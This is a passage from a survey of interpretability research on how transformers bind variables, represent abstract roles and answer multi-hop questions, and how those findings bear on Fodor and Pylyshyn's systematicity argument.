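2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third word of each complete example, where they find the role A, and predict that A comes next.
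3. In later layers, retrieval heads turn the role back into a word. They look for the word with the role A in the third line and copy "ks".

In the last stage, the model uses the role A as a pointer, so it must already have bound A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that something like a binding ID links the two, but they didn't test this assumption.

### Separating roles from words

To distinguish heads that carry a role from heads that carry a word, Yang and colleagues patched vectors between prompts like these:

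| | Original | Different role, same answer | Same role, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac | iac ilege iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest | ptest yi ptest |
| To complete | ks ixe | ixe ks | ixe ks |
| Missing role | A | B | A |
| Right answer | ks | ks | ixe |

The middle prompt follows ABB, but its answer is also "ks", so copying a head's output from this prompt into the original one should have no effect if the head carries the word. If the head carries the role, the patch changes A to B and the model should favour "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. With the prompt on the right, only heads that carry the word should have an effect.

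The results matched the three stages. Patching roles had an effect in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching words had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. In each case, a fairly small number of heads produced the effect. When Yang and colleagues removed these heads one after another, starting with the most influential, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers, it fell to zero only after they had removed nearly all the heads in the model.

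They also compared the outputs of each type of head across prompts. Outputs that encode roles should be similar whenever the role is the same, whatever the word, while outputs that encode words should be similar whenever the word is the same. The table shows how strongly the actual similarities correlated with each prediction.

| Heads | Prediction for roles | Prediction for words |
|---|---|---|
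| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads thus contain some information about the word as well as the role. To test whether they also encode the role in the same form for all words, Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of words and tested it on completely different ones. It was over 98% accurate, both for these heads and for the symbolic induction heads.

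The symbolic induction heads are only partly symbolic, because they retrieve a role but find it mainly by position. Experiments with longer patterns such as AABA and ABCB showed that their queries and keys mainly encode a word's place within its example, and encode the role of the preceding word less strongly.

### Other models and tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments in 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three types of head, in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

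Much smaller models can learn the task if they are trained on it. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model learned abstract patterns of this kind. Li and Webb also found symbol abstraction heads in small models trained from scratch, but these models used a different method to complete the pattern. The models kept the two words of the incomplete example in separate subspaces of the last token's vector. If the pattern was ABB, the second word was already where the model reads its answer. If it was ABA, later layers rotated the vector to put the first word there.

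The three stages also appeared when the large models solved analogies based on letter strings, synonyms or antonyms. Many of the heads involved in the letter-string task were the same as for ABA and ABB. For synonyms and antonyms the overlap was small, and heads that mattered for one task sometimes had the opposite effect in another. The models therefore seem to use the same strategy in different tasks, but not a single set of heads for all variables.

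The roles may also depend on the prompt's format. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which summarise the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate (the two scores have a correlation of 0.86). *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites earlier research which found that function vectors can change a model's behaviour and still differ between prompt formats. Yang and colleagues used only one format for the ABA and ABB patterns.

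### Variables or approximations

If a model has variables in Marcus's sense, its operations treat all values alike, so it may make random mistakes but not mistakes that depend on the value. An accuracy of 95% doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes, so it isn't enough to tell whether the model has such variables.

In Wu and colleagues' model, the known failures depend on the answer's position and the program's length. Its mechanism for following references seems to treat letters and digits alike, but the model doesn't always use it. Exoo and colleagues' model more clearly treated variables differently during training. For thousands of steps, its lookup worked for other variables but not for *b*. The final model has no known exception of this kind. A model can therefore begin with a rule that works for most variables and later extend it to the rest.

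Some models learn which words go in which place instead of a rule that applies to any two words. Li and Webb trained models on patterns in which each word always had the same role, either A or B. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on new examples that kept these roles but failed when the words swapped roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed the same test.

The evidence for Llama-3.1-70B is mixed. The decoder's success with new words shows that the heads' outputs contain a representation of the role that doesn't depend on the word. But the outputs also contain traces of the word, and later heads may respond to those too. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the three stages. They suggested that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than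 others even when the logical form is the same. Testing this would require checking whether the traces of particular words predict the model's mistakes.

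## Whether architecture or training data produces the structure

Transformers may learn to bind attributes, follow references and represent abstract roles because of their architecture or because of their training data. In the first explanation, attention already works much like a memory lookup, so training has little left to add. In the second, memorising and guessing stop working when the training examples are varied enough, and many kinds of network might then arrive at the same solution. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing either the architecture or the data while keeping the other fixed.

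### Training on code

Early evidence for the importance of data came from the boxes test. Kim and Schuster suspected that a GPT-3.5 model did better than GPT-3 because it was trained on code, since writing correct code requires keeping track of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tests this idea on pairs of open models. In each pair, one model is the other with additional training on code.

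Additional training on code clearly helped Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B with boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were minor for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Additional training on mathematics did not consistently help. FLoat, the arithmetic model that did well when the boxes' contents never changed, got only 5.9% of the changed boxes right, barely more than the original Llama 7B.

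As Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, the code-trained model in such a pair has also had more training in total. They therefore trained 374-million-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of data and varied only the share of code, from 0 to 90%. More code made the models better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into logical formulas when the sentences combined familiar parts in new ways. On the hardest sentences in one version of the translation task, the trend corresponds to a gain of 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code. But more code made them worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, where the output is ordinary English. Petty and colleagues didn't test entity tracking.

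*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) raises the possibility that code may help with the format of the boxes test, which looks rather like a program, more than with entity tracking in general. On the paper's short stories, a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as the human participants, after training on 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language. The model only had to give a correct continuation a higher probability than an incorrect one, which is much easier than listing everything in a box. Its training data also included some code, so the result doesn't show that models can learn entity tracking without code.

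In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B beat the code-trained CodeLlama-13B, but the Llama model is more than five times as large. Finished models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so the more informative experiments train small networks from scratch.

### Different architectures on the same data

In associative recall, a standard test of retrieval, the input is a list of pairs followed by the first member of one of them, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and the network has to answer "3". Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained three networks of similar size on lists of 16 pairs:

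| Architecture | How it carries information forward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | A separate vector for every token | 100% |
| Mamba | A memory of fixed size, updated depending on the input | 97.8% |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | A memory of fixed size | 0.5% |

The LSTM did no better than guessing, and Mamba took 2.5 times as many passes through the data as the transformer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that attention can retrieve any earlier item by its content, an ability the other designs lack or can only approximate.

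Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used longer lists of 32 pairs and examined how each network finds the answer. They replaced the "C" in the list with a wrong letter, which ruins the answer, and then restored the original vector at one later token at a time. In the transformer, restoring the vector at "3" was enough to recover the answer. That vector therefore contains "C", and the final "C" can use the letter to find it, as in lexical retrieval. Based, a hybrid of two simpler components, found the answer in the same way and was 99% accurate.

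Mamba reached 91% using a different mechanism. Each of its layers begins with a short convolution, which mixes a token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. In nearly all the successful versions of the network, this step carried the "C" past the "3" to the next letter, "F". When Arora and colleagues removed the convolutions, Mamba could no longer learn the task.

A further experiment used sequences generated with a grammar, so that the two members of a pair no longer had to be adjacent. Mamba could learn this task without the convolutions, by storing the first member at the position of the second, as the transformer does. A network's components therefore affect which method it learns, but the same network can learn a different method from different data.

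### The flip rate

Li and Webb made the most direct comparison of the two explanations by training networks on the patterns ABA and ABB. Each prompt has five words, for example "iac ilege iac ks ixe". The first three words follow ABA, so the correct sixth word is "ks". If the third word were "ilege", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "ixe".

To test whether a network represents the roles A and B independently of the words, Li and Webb edited the role:

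1. They collected 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words, and averaged the vectors at the third word for each pattern.
2. They subtracted the ABA average from the ABB average. Because the words are the same in both sets, the difference should contain only the change of role.
3. They added this difference to the third word's vectors in a new ABA prompt, at every layer, or subtracted it in a new ABB prompt.

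The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other rule's answer, which in the example means "ixe" instead of "ks". A high flip rate is good evidence that the network uses a shared representation, because an average over other words would have little effect if the network had a separate code for the role of each word.

### Varying the data

Li and Webb varied four properties of the training data, using a transformer with the same design as GPT-2 small:

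| Property | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Words that always have the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | close to 100% |
| Rules, with a vocabulary of 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because the models with few examples simply memorised them and failed on new prompts.

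The second row is more informative, because these models solved the task at every level of bias. When each word always had the same role, they could identify the role from the word alone, without comparing it with the others, and the low flip rate suggests that they did. These flip rates come from prompts in which the words had swapped roles, so they also reflect how poorly this shortcut works on such prompts. Models with larger vocabularies handled the swapped prompts well, presumably because memorizing the roles of 10,000 words is harder than learning to compare them.

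The two conditions compared in the last row differ in pattern length as well as in the number of rules. The ten rules describe five-word patterns, such as ABABA, while the two rules describe three-word patterns, so the longer patterns may have contributed to the higher flip rate.

Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a model first solved 95% of the problems. For the two smallest vocabularies, the rate rose sharply if training continued long after that point. Limited data may therefore delay an abstract solution rather than prevent it. Wu and colleagues' model similarly relied on shortcuts before it learned to follow references.

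Network size matters too. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a model with two layers and about half a million parameters already had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, while the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the shortcut. If so, limiting a model's size can make a shortcut impractical, just as variety in the data can.

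### Removing attention

Li and Webb then kept the data varied, with 10,000 words, and removed features of the transformer that might help it represent roles:

- They gave each position in the input its own feed-forward weights, so that the model could not reuse what it learned about one position at another. The flip rate was 100%.
- They used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. The flip rate was again 100%.
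- They replaced the product of query and key with a small network that computes the attention score. The flip rate was about 90% on average and varied more between runs.

Finally, they removed attention and trained a plain MLP, which receives all the word vectors joined into one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. With biased data, its flip rate was lower the more often a word's identity revealed its role, as with the transformer.

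The transformer reached top accuracy in about half as many training steps as the MLP (roughly 20,000 versus 40,000). Its advantage in total computation may be smaller, because the MLP has less than a fifth as many parameters, so each of its steps should need less computation.

The flip rate is also weaker evidence about the MLP than about the transformer. In the transformer, the edit changes only the vectors at the third word. After its first layer, an MLP has no separate vectors for the words, so Li and Webb had to add the difference to its whole internal vector. The result shows that the MLP has a signal for the rule that works for any words, but not that it attaches a role to a particular word. How the MLP computes its answer is unknown.

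### The same comparison for binding

To test whether the results extend to binding, Li and Webb trained networks on sequences of arbitrary tokens structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They edited the vectors at the final token, replacing the average for questions about the first pair with the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. A flip means the network gives the other entity's attribute.

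The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five words and close to 100% with larger ones. It fell from 100% to 44% when each word appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute. Ordinary language has a similar bias, since "Alice" is rarely an attribute and "friendly" is rarely an entity. Large language models still use binding IDs, perhaps because their vocabularies are large.

The transformer and a plain MLP both had a 100% flip rate on this task. However, the edit changes the signal at the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt swapped the matching tags on the entity and the attribute. With only two pairs, the edit also can't distinguish an index for "second pair" from a signal for "the other pair".

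All these networks are small, and in the main experiments they read only five words at a time. The transformers also learned only the symbol abstraction heads, which are one part of the mechanism found in Llama-3.1-70B. Li and Webb suggest that learning the heads that apply the rule to a new example might require a greater variety of rules.

### Training on images

Data can also change how a model retrieves a bound item. Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that describe coloured shapes and then assign a label to each shape. For example, if the circle is red and is labelled "item a", the answer to a question about "red" is "item a", so the model has to get from the colour to the shape and then to the label.

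The text-only model did this by position. Both the question and the label picked up an index for the shape's place in the description, and the model matched the two indices. The vector for the shape never contained its colour. This method worked for lists as short as those in training, but often failed on longer ones.

Buzeta and colleagues then replaced the descriptions with pictures. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't predict its label. After this training, the model copied the colour into the vector for the shape and searched by content. They call this symbolic binding, and it corresponds to lexical retrieval. The model kept this method when they went back to text, which raised its accuracy on longer lists from 37.2% to 69.5%.

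Pictures also make the input longer, and the extra length alone could have helped. As a control, Buzeta and colleagues inserted 100 meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text. This raised accuracy to 57.5%, but retrieval stayed mostly positional. Combining this training with the pictures gave 83.6%.

The picture training started from a model that had already trained with the meaningless tokens and on an additional task linking colours to shapes, so the difference between 57.5% and 69.5% may not come from the pictures alone. The change of method is better evidence that the pictures had an effect, because it appeared in all the picture-trained runs and in none of the text-only ones.

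Released models show a similar but smaller difference. The vision-language version of Qwen3 8B scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for the language model. Its ratio of lexical to positional retrieval was also higher, at 2.46 versus 1.82. In the two previous generations of Qwen, the ratio differed by only about 0.1 between the vision-language and language models.

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the irregularity of natural text already discourages purely positional retrieval, which could explain the mixture of methods that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in language models. Enouen and Galhotra found that the balance between these methods also varies with how a model encodes position, so the data are not the only influence.

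### Longer inputs and new words

The success of MLPs on five-word inputs doesn't show that they could replace attention in a language model. Li and Webb's MLP has separate weights for each of its 16 token positions, so it can't process longer text, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, tested how MLPs perform as inputs get longer. In one task, each input contained several examples of a linear relationship between numbers, and the network had to apply the same relationship to a new case. Given enough computation, a plain MLP did about as well as a transformer on short inputs, but it failed completely with more than 26 examples. Another network without attention, which alternates between mixing information across positions and processing each position separately, did not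 have this problem. This suggests that long inputs require an efficient way to combine information across positions, but not necessarily attention.

Their results also suggest that training data matters. When the training set contained only a few different relationships, the transformer and both networks without attention memorised them. With more relationships, all three switched to working out the relationship from the examples, though the transformer needed somewhat fewer relationships to switch.

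A harder test, the first of the three that follow from Marcus's idea of a variable, uses words that never occurred in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that a plain MLP trained by the usual methods can't learn to apply patterns such as ABA to new symbols, however long it trains. In the proof, each symbol has its own input to the network. If a symbol never occurs in training, the weights attached to its input get no training signal, so the network can't distinguish it from other unseen symbols. Transformers can generalise to such symbols under suitable conditions.

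The proof doesn't contradict Li and Webb, whose test prompts combined familiar words in new ways. Their MLP also uses the same vector for a word at every position, which the proof doesn't assume. But the proof shows that two networks with the same flip rate can handle a new word differently.

The evidence suggests that training data is the main reason a network learns an abstract rule instead of a shortcut, at least on small tasks. Architecture has more influence on how quickly a network learns the rule, how long an input it can handle and whether the rule extends to new symbols. Language models must process long texts and unfamiliar names, so attention may contribute much more to their abilities than the five-word experiments suggest. Measuring that contribution would require similar comparisons on ordinary text, where Tong and Pehlevan consider it unclear how MLPs would perform.

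## What the findings say about compositional reasoning

Long before language models could answer questions about Alice and Bob, critics argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of system for compositional reasoning, which means solving new problems by combining known parts and operations in new arrangements. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made the best-known case against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Together with Marcus's later work on variables, it suggests this argument:

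1. Compositional reasoning requires representations built from parts, and operations that respond to how the parts are arranged.
2. A network without such structure built in learns associations instead. If it does acquire the structure, it merely implements a symbolic system.
3. Therefore, such a network either fails to reason compositionally or adds nothing to the symbolic theory.

McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes the conclusion as a dilemma for anyone who offers neural networks as a theory of thought.

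### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn start by observing that abilities come in clusters. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, so speakers of a language must know something other than a list of phrases. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different roles. Inferential abilities cluster in the same way. Anyone who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also do so when the sentence names four people.

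The networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised had one node for "A and B" and another for "A", with a connection that let the first activate the second. The node for "A and B" doesn't contain the node for "A", so a network could have this connection and lack the corresponding one for "A and B and C". A conjunctive code, like the one in the red square example, doesn't help either, because its feature for "John as the one who loves" has no part in common with its feature for "John as the one who is loved". A designer could add all the missing nodes by hand, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that explains why minds never have such gaps. The only one they knew of was a symbolic architecture.

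Marcus, in the chapter *Relations between Variables* of *The Algebraic Mind*, takes a more moderate position. Suppose a network has a single input node whose activity is the number *x*. With a connection of strength *m* and a constant *b*, it computes

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + *b*

and therefore applies one rule to every number, whatever examples it learned from. A network with a separate node for each binary digit can also represent a rule such as "copy the input", but it doesn't have to, because it can learn each digit separately. If it does learn the rule, Marcus counts it as implementing symbol manipulation, not as an alternative to it.

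Smolensky rejected both sides of the dilemma. His tensor products show that a vector can have constituents even if no single entry stands for any of them. But he didn't think these constituents had to behave exactly like symbols. In an example that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, he suggests that "coffee" would contribute something different to the representations of a can with coffee, a tree with coffee and a man with coffee. They reply that similar meanings are not enough for logic. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, but it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises.

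### Does compositional reasoning need structure?

Representing relations requires some structure, because a plain sum of word vectors is the same for "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary". Reusable parts matter for handling new combinations, since a separate code for each combination would be enough for a system that only had to handle ones it had already learned.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case also depends on how systematic people are. In Marcus and colleagues' infant study, seven-month-olds heard two minutes of patterns such as "ga na ga" and then looked longer when new syllables broke the pattern, as in "wo fe fe". This suggests that they had learned something that applies to any syllable. But Marcus also describes an experiment in which people learned to correct for altered feedback while pointing with a computer mouse. They applied the correction mainly near where they had practised, so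 human learning doesn't always produce general rules.

Adults are not perfectly systematic in more abstract tasks either. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who has studied how people learn mathematics, estimates that adults learning something new give the systematic answer perhaps 70% to 90% of the time. In one of the researcher's experiments, people worked through examples from group theory and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules.

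Such errors don't prove that people lack structured representations, since a symbolic system with limited memory would also make errors. But they weaken the case for requiring a network to be perfectly systematic. If human reasoning is only roughly systematic, a roughly systematic network can't be ruled out as a model of it.

### The mechanisms as counterexamples

One clear exception would refute the general claim that networks without built-in symbols learn only associations. Exoo and colleagues' small transformer is probably the best candidate, because it looks up a variable's value and then adds it with the same operation it uses for plain numbers. Wu and colleagues' model follows chains of references longer than any in its training data. In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues found heads that turn words into roles, continue a pattern of roles and turn the result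 back into a word. They interpret this as a form of symbol processing that emerged from training.

Interventions are essential to this case because Fodor and Pylyshyn require that the structure of a representation cause the system's behaviour. An experiment that swaps two tags and gets the other person's city provides the right kind of evidence. A successful probe isn't enough, because a network could contain structured representations that don't affect its behaviour.

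The evidence from tensor products is somewhat indirect, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs of word and role only from their equation. Those pairs may have appeared many times in the language model's training data.

That difference could explain why networks often have compositional representations and still do badly on new combinations. In a study that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations it encounters.

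They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that gives every word its own vector. In its vectors, king − man + woman is roughly equal to queen. This regularity comes from training on all four words. If "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would have stayed at an arbitrary starting value, and the equation would fail. Tests that withhold combinations from the network's own training, as Exoo and colleagues did, are therefore stronger evidence of compositional reasoning.

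### What makes a network systematic

Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism now has at least a partial answer. Li and Webb's networks learned roles word by word when trained on biased data, which makes them the kind of piecemeal system Fodor and Pylyshyn described. With more varied data, the same architecture represented roles independently of words. So Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour, but systematic behaviour doesn't require a symbolic architecture.

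Another way to encourage systematic behaviour is meta-learning, which Griffiths, Lake and colleagues discuss in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and new cases to solve, rather than on one task with many examples. This gives it practice at generalising, and when the tasks require new combinations, training rewards it for treating the parts as reusable. Small networks trained this way infer and combine rules much as people do, and make some of the same mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues see a similar process in language models, which learn to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

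A defender of the sceptical argument could reply that transformers have built-in structure. Attention lets information at one position direct the model to another position, and Griffiths and colleagues themselves compare this to the memory addressing that symbolic computation depends on. On this view, the transformer's success supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the design includes part of a symbolic machine.

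This objection has some merit. A transformer is not the kind of network they criticised, and attention probably makes a large difference for long texts and unfamiliar words. But attention only provides a way to look items up by address. Training has to determine the addresses, which words share one and what to do with the retrieved item. Structure can also emerge without attention. Li and Webb's plain MLP had a general signal for the rule, and McCoy and colleagues found representations that fit tensor products in MLPs and recurrent networks trained on lists. Griffiths and colleagues add that new architectures alone did not solve the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data have still failed to generalise systematically.

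### Approximate symbols

Even where the mechanisms work, they are not exact. Order indices become less distinct in the middle of a list, Wu and colleagues' model kept a shortcut for some programs, and the removal tag suppresses an object whichever box it was in. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues see such imprecision as support for limitivism, their term for the view that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately. Limitivism lies between eliminativism, which leaves symbols out of theories of thought, and implementationalism, which holds that a successful network must contain an exact symbol system.

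Their most interesting evidence comes from decoding complex sentences. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS-20b's vector at the full stop. It was 71% accurate on vectors from a middle layer. Accuracy rose to 96% when they gave it vectors computed from their tensor product equation, although it had trained only on real ones. They conclude that the real vectors contain an imprecise version of the structure that the equation captures cleanly.

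Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Any equation that keeps only the information needed for decoding will make decoding easier, and the information it leaves out may be useful to the language model for other purposes. The result is good evidence that the roles matter, but it doesn't show that larger or better-trained models come closer to exact symbols. McCoy and colleagues don't specify which limit they mean.

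The imprecision also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that networks add nothing new. They compare networks to molecules in geology, where modelling the molecules in a rock doesn't produce a new theory of rocks. The comparison would be fair if a network implemented a symbol system exactly, because the symbolic description would then be enough to predict its answers. But models with blurred order indices confuse neighbouring boxes more than distant ones, and nothing would make a program that stores boxes at exact addresses do this. To predict these mistakes, we need to know how the network represents order.

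Many of these errors follow directly from the way the model encodes and retrieves information, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could not convincingly treat them as faults in the hardware, as they could if the errors were rare or random. McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from exact symbols may even be useful, for example by letting a model combine rules with the statistical regularities of language.

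### Where symbols belong in the explanation

Griffiths and colleagues apply to the dispute two of the three levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. A computational-level theory describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. An algorithmic-level theory describes the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution. Logic, for instance, can describe which conclusions are valid without describing how anyone reaches them.

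They argue that symbols remain important at the computational level, because language models learn from data that symbolic systems generate, such as code, mathematics and language itself. What has weakened is the traditional evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. That evidence consisted of abilities that neural networks supposedly couldn't have:

- Compositionality: language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, such as Shakespearean verse and a proof that there are infinitely many primes.
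- Productivity: about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
- Learning from few examples: after suitable meta-learning, a network can learn a formal language from a small number of examples.

Since networks now do these things too, the abilities no longer show that human minds work with symbols.

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks still differ from people in some respects. Misspellings, unusual capitalisation or a change of tone can make language models respond unsafely to dangerous requests, and this behaviour looks more piecemeal than systematic. Language models also learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on that little are much less capable. An explanation of how networks acquire symbol-like abilities may therefore not apply to children.

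This position is in some tension with the experiments inside the models. Griffiths and colleagues generally describe the networks' processes as subsymbolic, though they allow that a better understanding might reveal symbolic systems. McCoy, one of those colleagues, and his co-authors wrote a year later that symbols matter in the models' internal processing as well as in their training. Yang and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *Whither symbols*, also describe the internal mechanisms as symbolic. If they are right, the old behavioural arguments for symbols at the algorithmic level may have failed just as direct evidence for such symbols was appearing, at least in artificial networks.

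### Multi-hop questions

A sceptic could accept all of these mechanisms and still object that binding two items is not the same as composing operations. A harder test is a multi-hop question, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?", in which the answer to one step is the starting point of the next.

The question of which city Bob lives in also has two steps, from Bob to Thailand and from Thailand to Bangkok. But it is easier than it looks, because "Thailand" appears in the text. The model can collect facts about Thailand at that word, before the question appears, and then retrieve the right one. The wife's name appears nowhere in the question. Even if the vector for *x* contains her name, the early layers have no token at which to collect facts about her. To answer immediately, the model must identify her partway through the layers and then look up her mother in the remaining layers.

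The model could also answer without taking either step. If the names of *x* and his mother-in-law often occur together in the training data, the model may have learned that association directly.

### What the theorems say

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated what a transformer needs to answer such questions. In their setting, each of *R* relations pairs *N* subjects with one another at random. A question names one subject and *k* relations to apply in order.

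They describe two ways to answer without writing down intermediate steps, each using *k* layers. One is to store a table of all *NR* facts in every layer. To find the mother of *x*'s wife, the first layer looks up his wife and the second looks up her mother. The other is to put the answers to all possible questions about the subject into its vector in advance, so that each layer only discards the answers that don't fit the next relation. With ten relations, there are 100 two-hop questions about a person and 1,000 three-hop questions.

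If the model can write down the intermediate answers, one layer is enough. The model writes the wife's name, which then becomes part of the input. The vector for her name already contains her mother's name, so the second hop is an ordinary single-fact question. Writing the name works like dereferencing, because it turns an answer into something the model can look up.

The table shows how the requirements grow and their rough sizes for three hops, a million people and ten relations. It leaves out constant factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

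| Method | Layers | Length of the vectors | Width of the feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of facts in every layer | *k* (3) | *k* + log *N* + log *R* (about 26) | *NR* (10 million) |
| All answers in the subject's vector | *k* (3) | *R*ᵏ log *N* + *k* (about 20,000) | *R*ᵏ log *N* (about 20,000) |
| Written steps | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* (about 200) | *R* log *N* (about 200) |

The resources needed grow exponentially with the number of hops only when the model prepares all answers in advance. With tables, each additional hop requires another layer with another copy of the facts, so the requirement is large but grows linearly.

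Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a lower limit for any transformer that answers every question correctly without written steps. Let *D* be the number of bits in a subject's vector and *W* the number of bits in the attention and feed-forward weights. Then

*W* ≥ max(*G*, *L*) − *RD*

*G* = (*R* − 1)*N* log₂(*N*/*e*) − *ND*

*L* = *p*[*R*ᵏ(log₂ *N* − 1) − *D*]

where *e* is about 2.718 and *p* is *N*/(2*R*²ᵏ), rounded down. Both terms come from counting. *G* compares the information in all the facts with what the *N* subject vectors can hold. Whatever doesn't fit has to be in the weights. *L* makes the same comparison for the *R*ᵏ answers that one subject can lead to, and multiplies the shortfall by the number of subjects whose sets of answers can be kept separate.

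For realistic sizes, this limit is very weak. With a million people and ten relations, *G* is positive only if a vector holds fewer than about 166 bits. For two hops, *L* is positive only below about 1,900 bits, and for three hops *p* is zero, so *L* disappears. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, far above both thresholds. The theorem therefore establishes a trade-off for very large numbers of subjects, but it can't explain why an actual language model gets a two-hop question wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is probably too low for vectors of intermediate size.

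The constructions are more informative, because they show why multi-hop questions are difficult to answer in a single pass through the layers. A model that stores a fact must also be able to use it in a layer after the previous hop is complete. Training might not produce this ability, since predicting ordinary text seldom requires every fact to be available in every layer.

### Two-hop recall in language models

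Experiments on pretrained models support this only in part. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude from earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Khandelwal and Pavlick, that language models often fail on multi-hop questions and use more than one method when they succeed. Sometimes they compute the intermediate answer as the vectors pass through the layers. Other times they seem to go more directly from the question to the final answer, without explicitly representing the intermediate one.

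A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of composition. A better test is to intervene on the intermediate answer. If an experimenter replaces the model's representation of the wife with that of another woman, a model that composes the two facts should name the other woman's mother, while a model that has learned a direct association should give the same answer.

Hochman and colleagues often found a second, usually deeper set of layers for a single fact, which suggests that the second hop is possible in one pass. These layers could perform it if they can also process a subject that the model has only just identified. The experiment doesn't test this, because the prompt named the subject.

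Writing out intermediate steps helps in practice as well as in theory. In experiments with small models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that both chain of thought and trainable subject vectors made multi-hop recall easier. They also cite a 2026 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that chain of thought improves language models' recall of facts.

### Written reasoning and mathematics

How well the sceptical argument holds up thus depends on whether the model answers in a single pass, which has a limited number of steps, or writes out its reasoning. We need to specify which case we mean when we ask whether networks "can reason compositionally".

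The strongest evidence of compositional reasoning in models that write comes from mathematics. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* describes how a language model found a counterexample in 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The conjecture says that if the determinant of a polynomial map's Jacobian is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is short enough to fit in a social media post, but the mathematician Terence Tao considered it very unlikely that a brute-force search would have found it. A language model also disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart and had been open for around 80 years.

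General-purpose models produced both results, not systems designed for mathematics. The models can't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them before. They had to combine known ideas and operations in a new way. The conclusion that neural networks fail at compositional reasoning therefore no longer holds for systems that write out their work.

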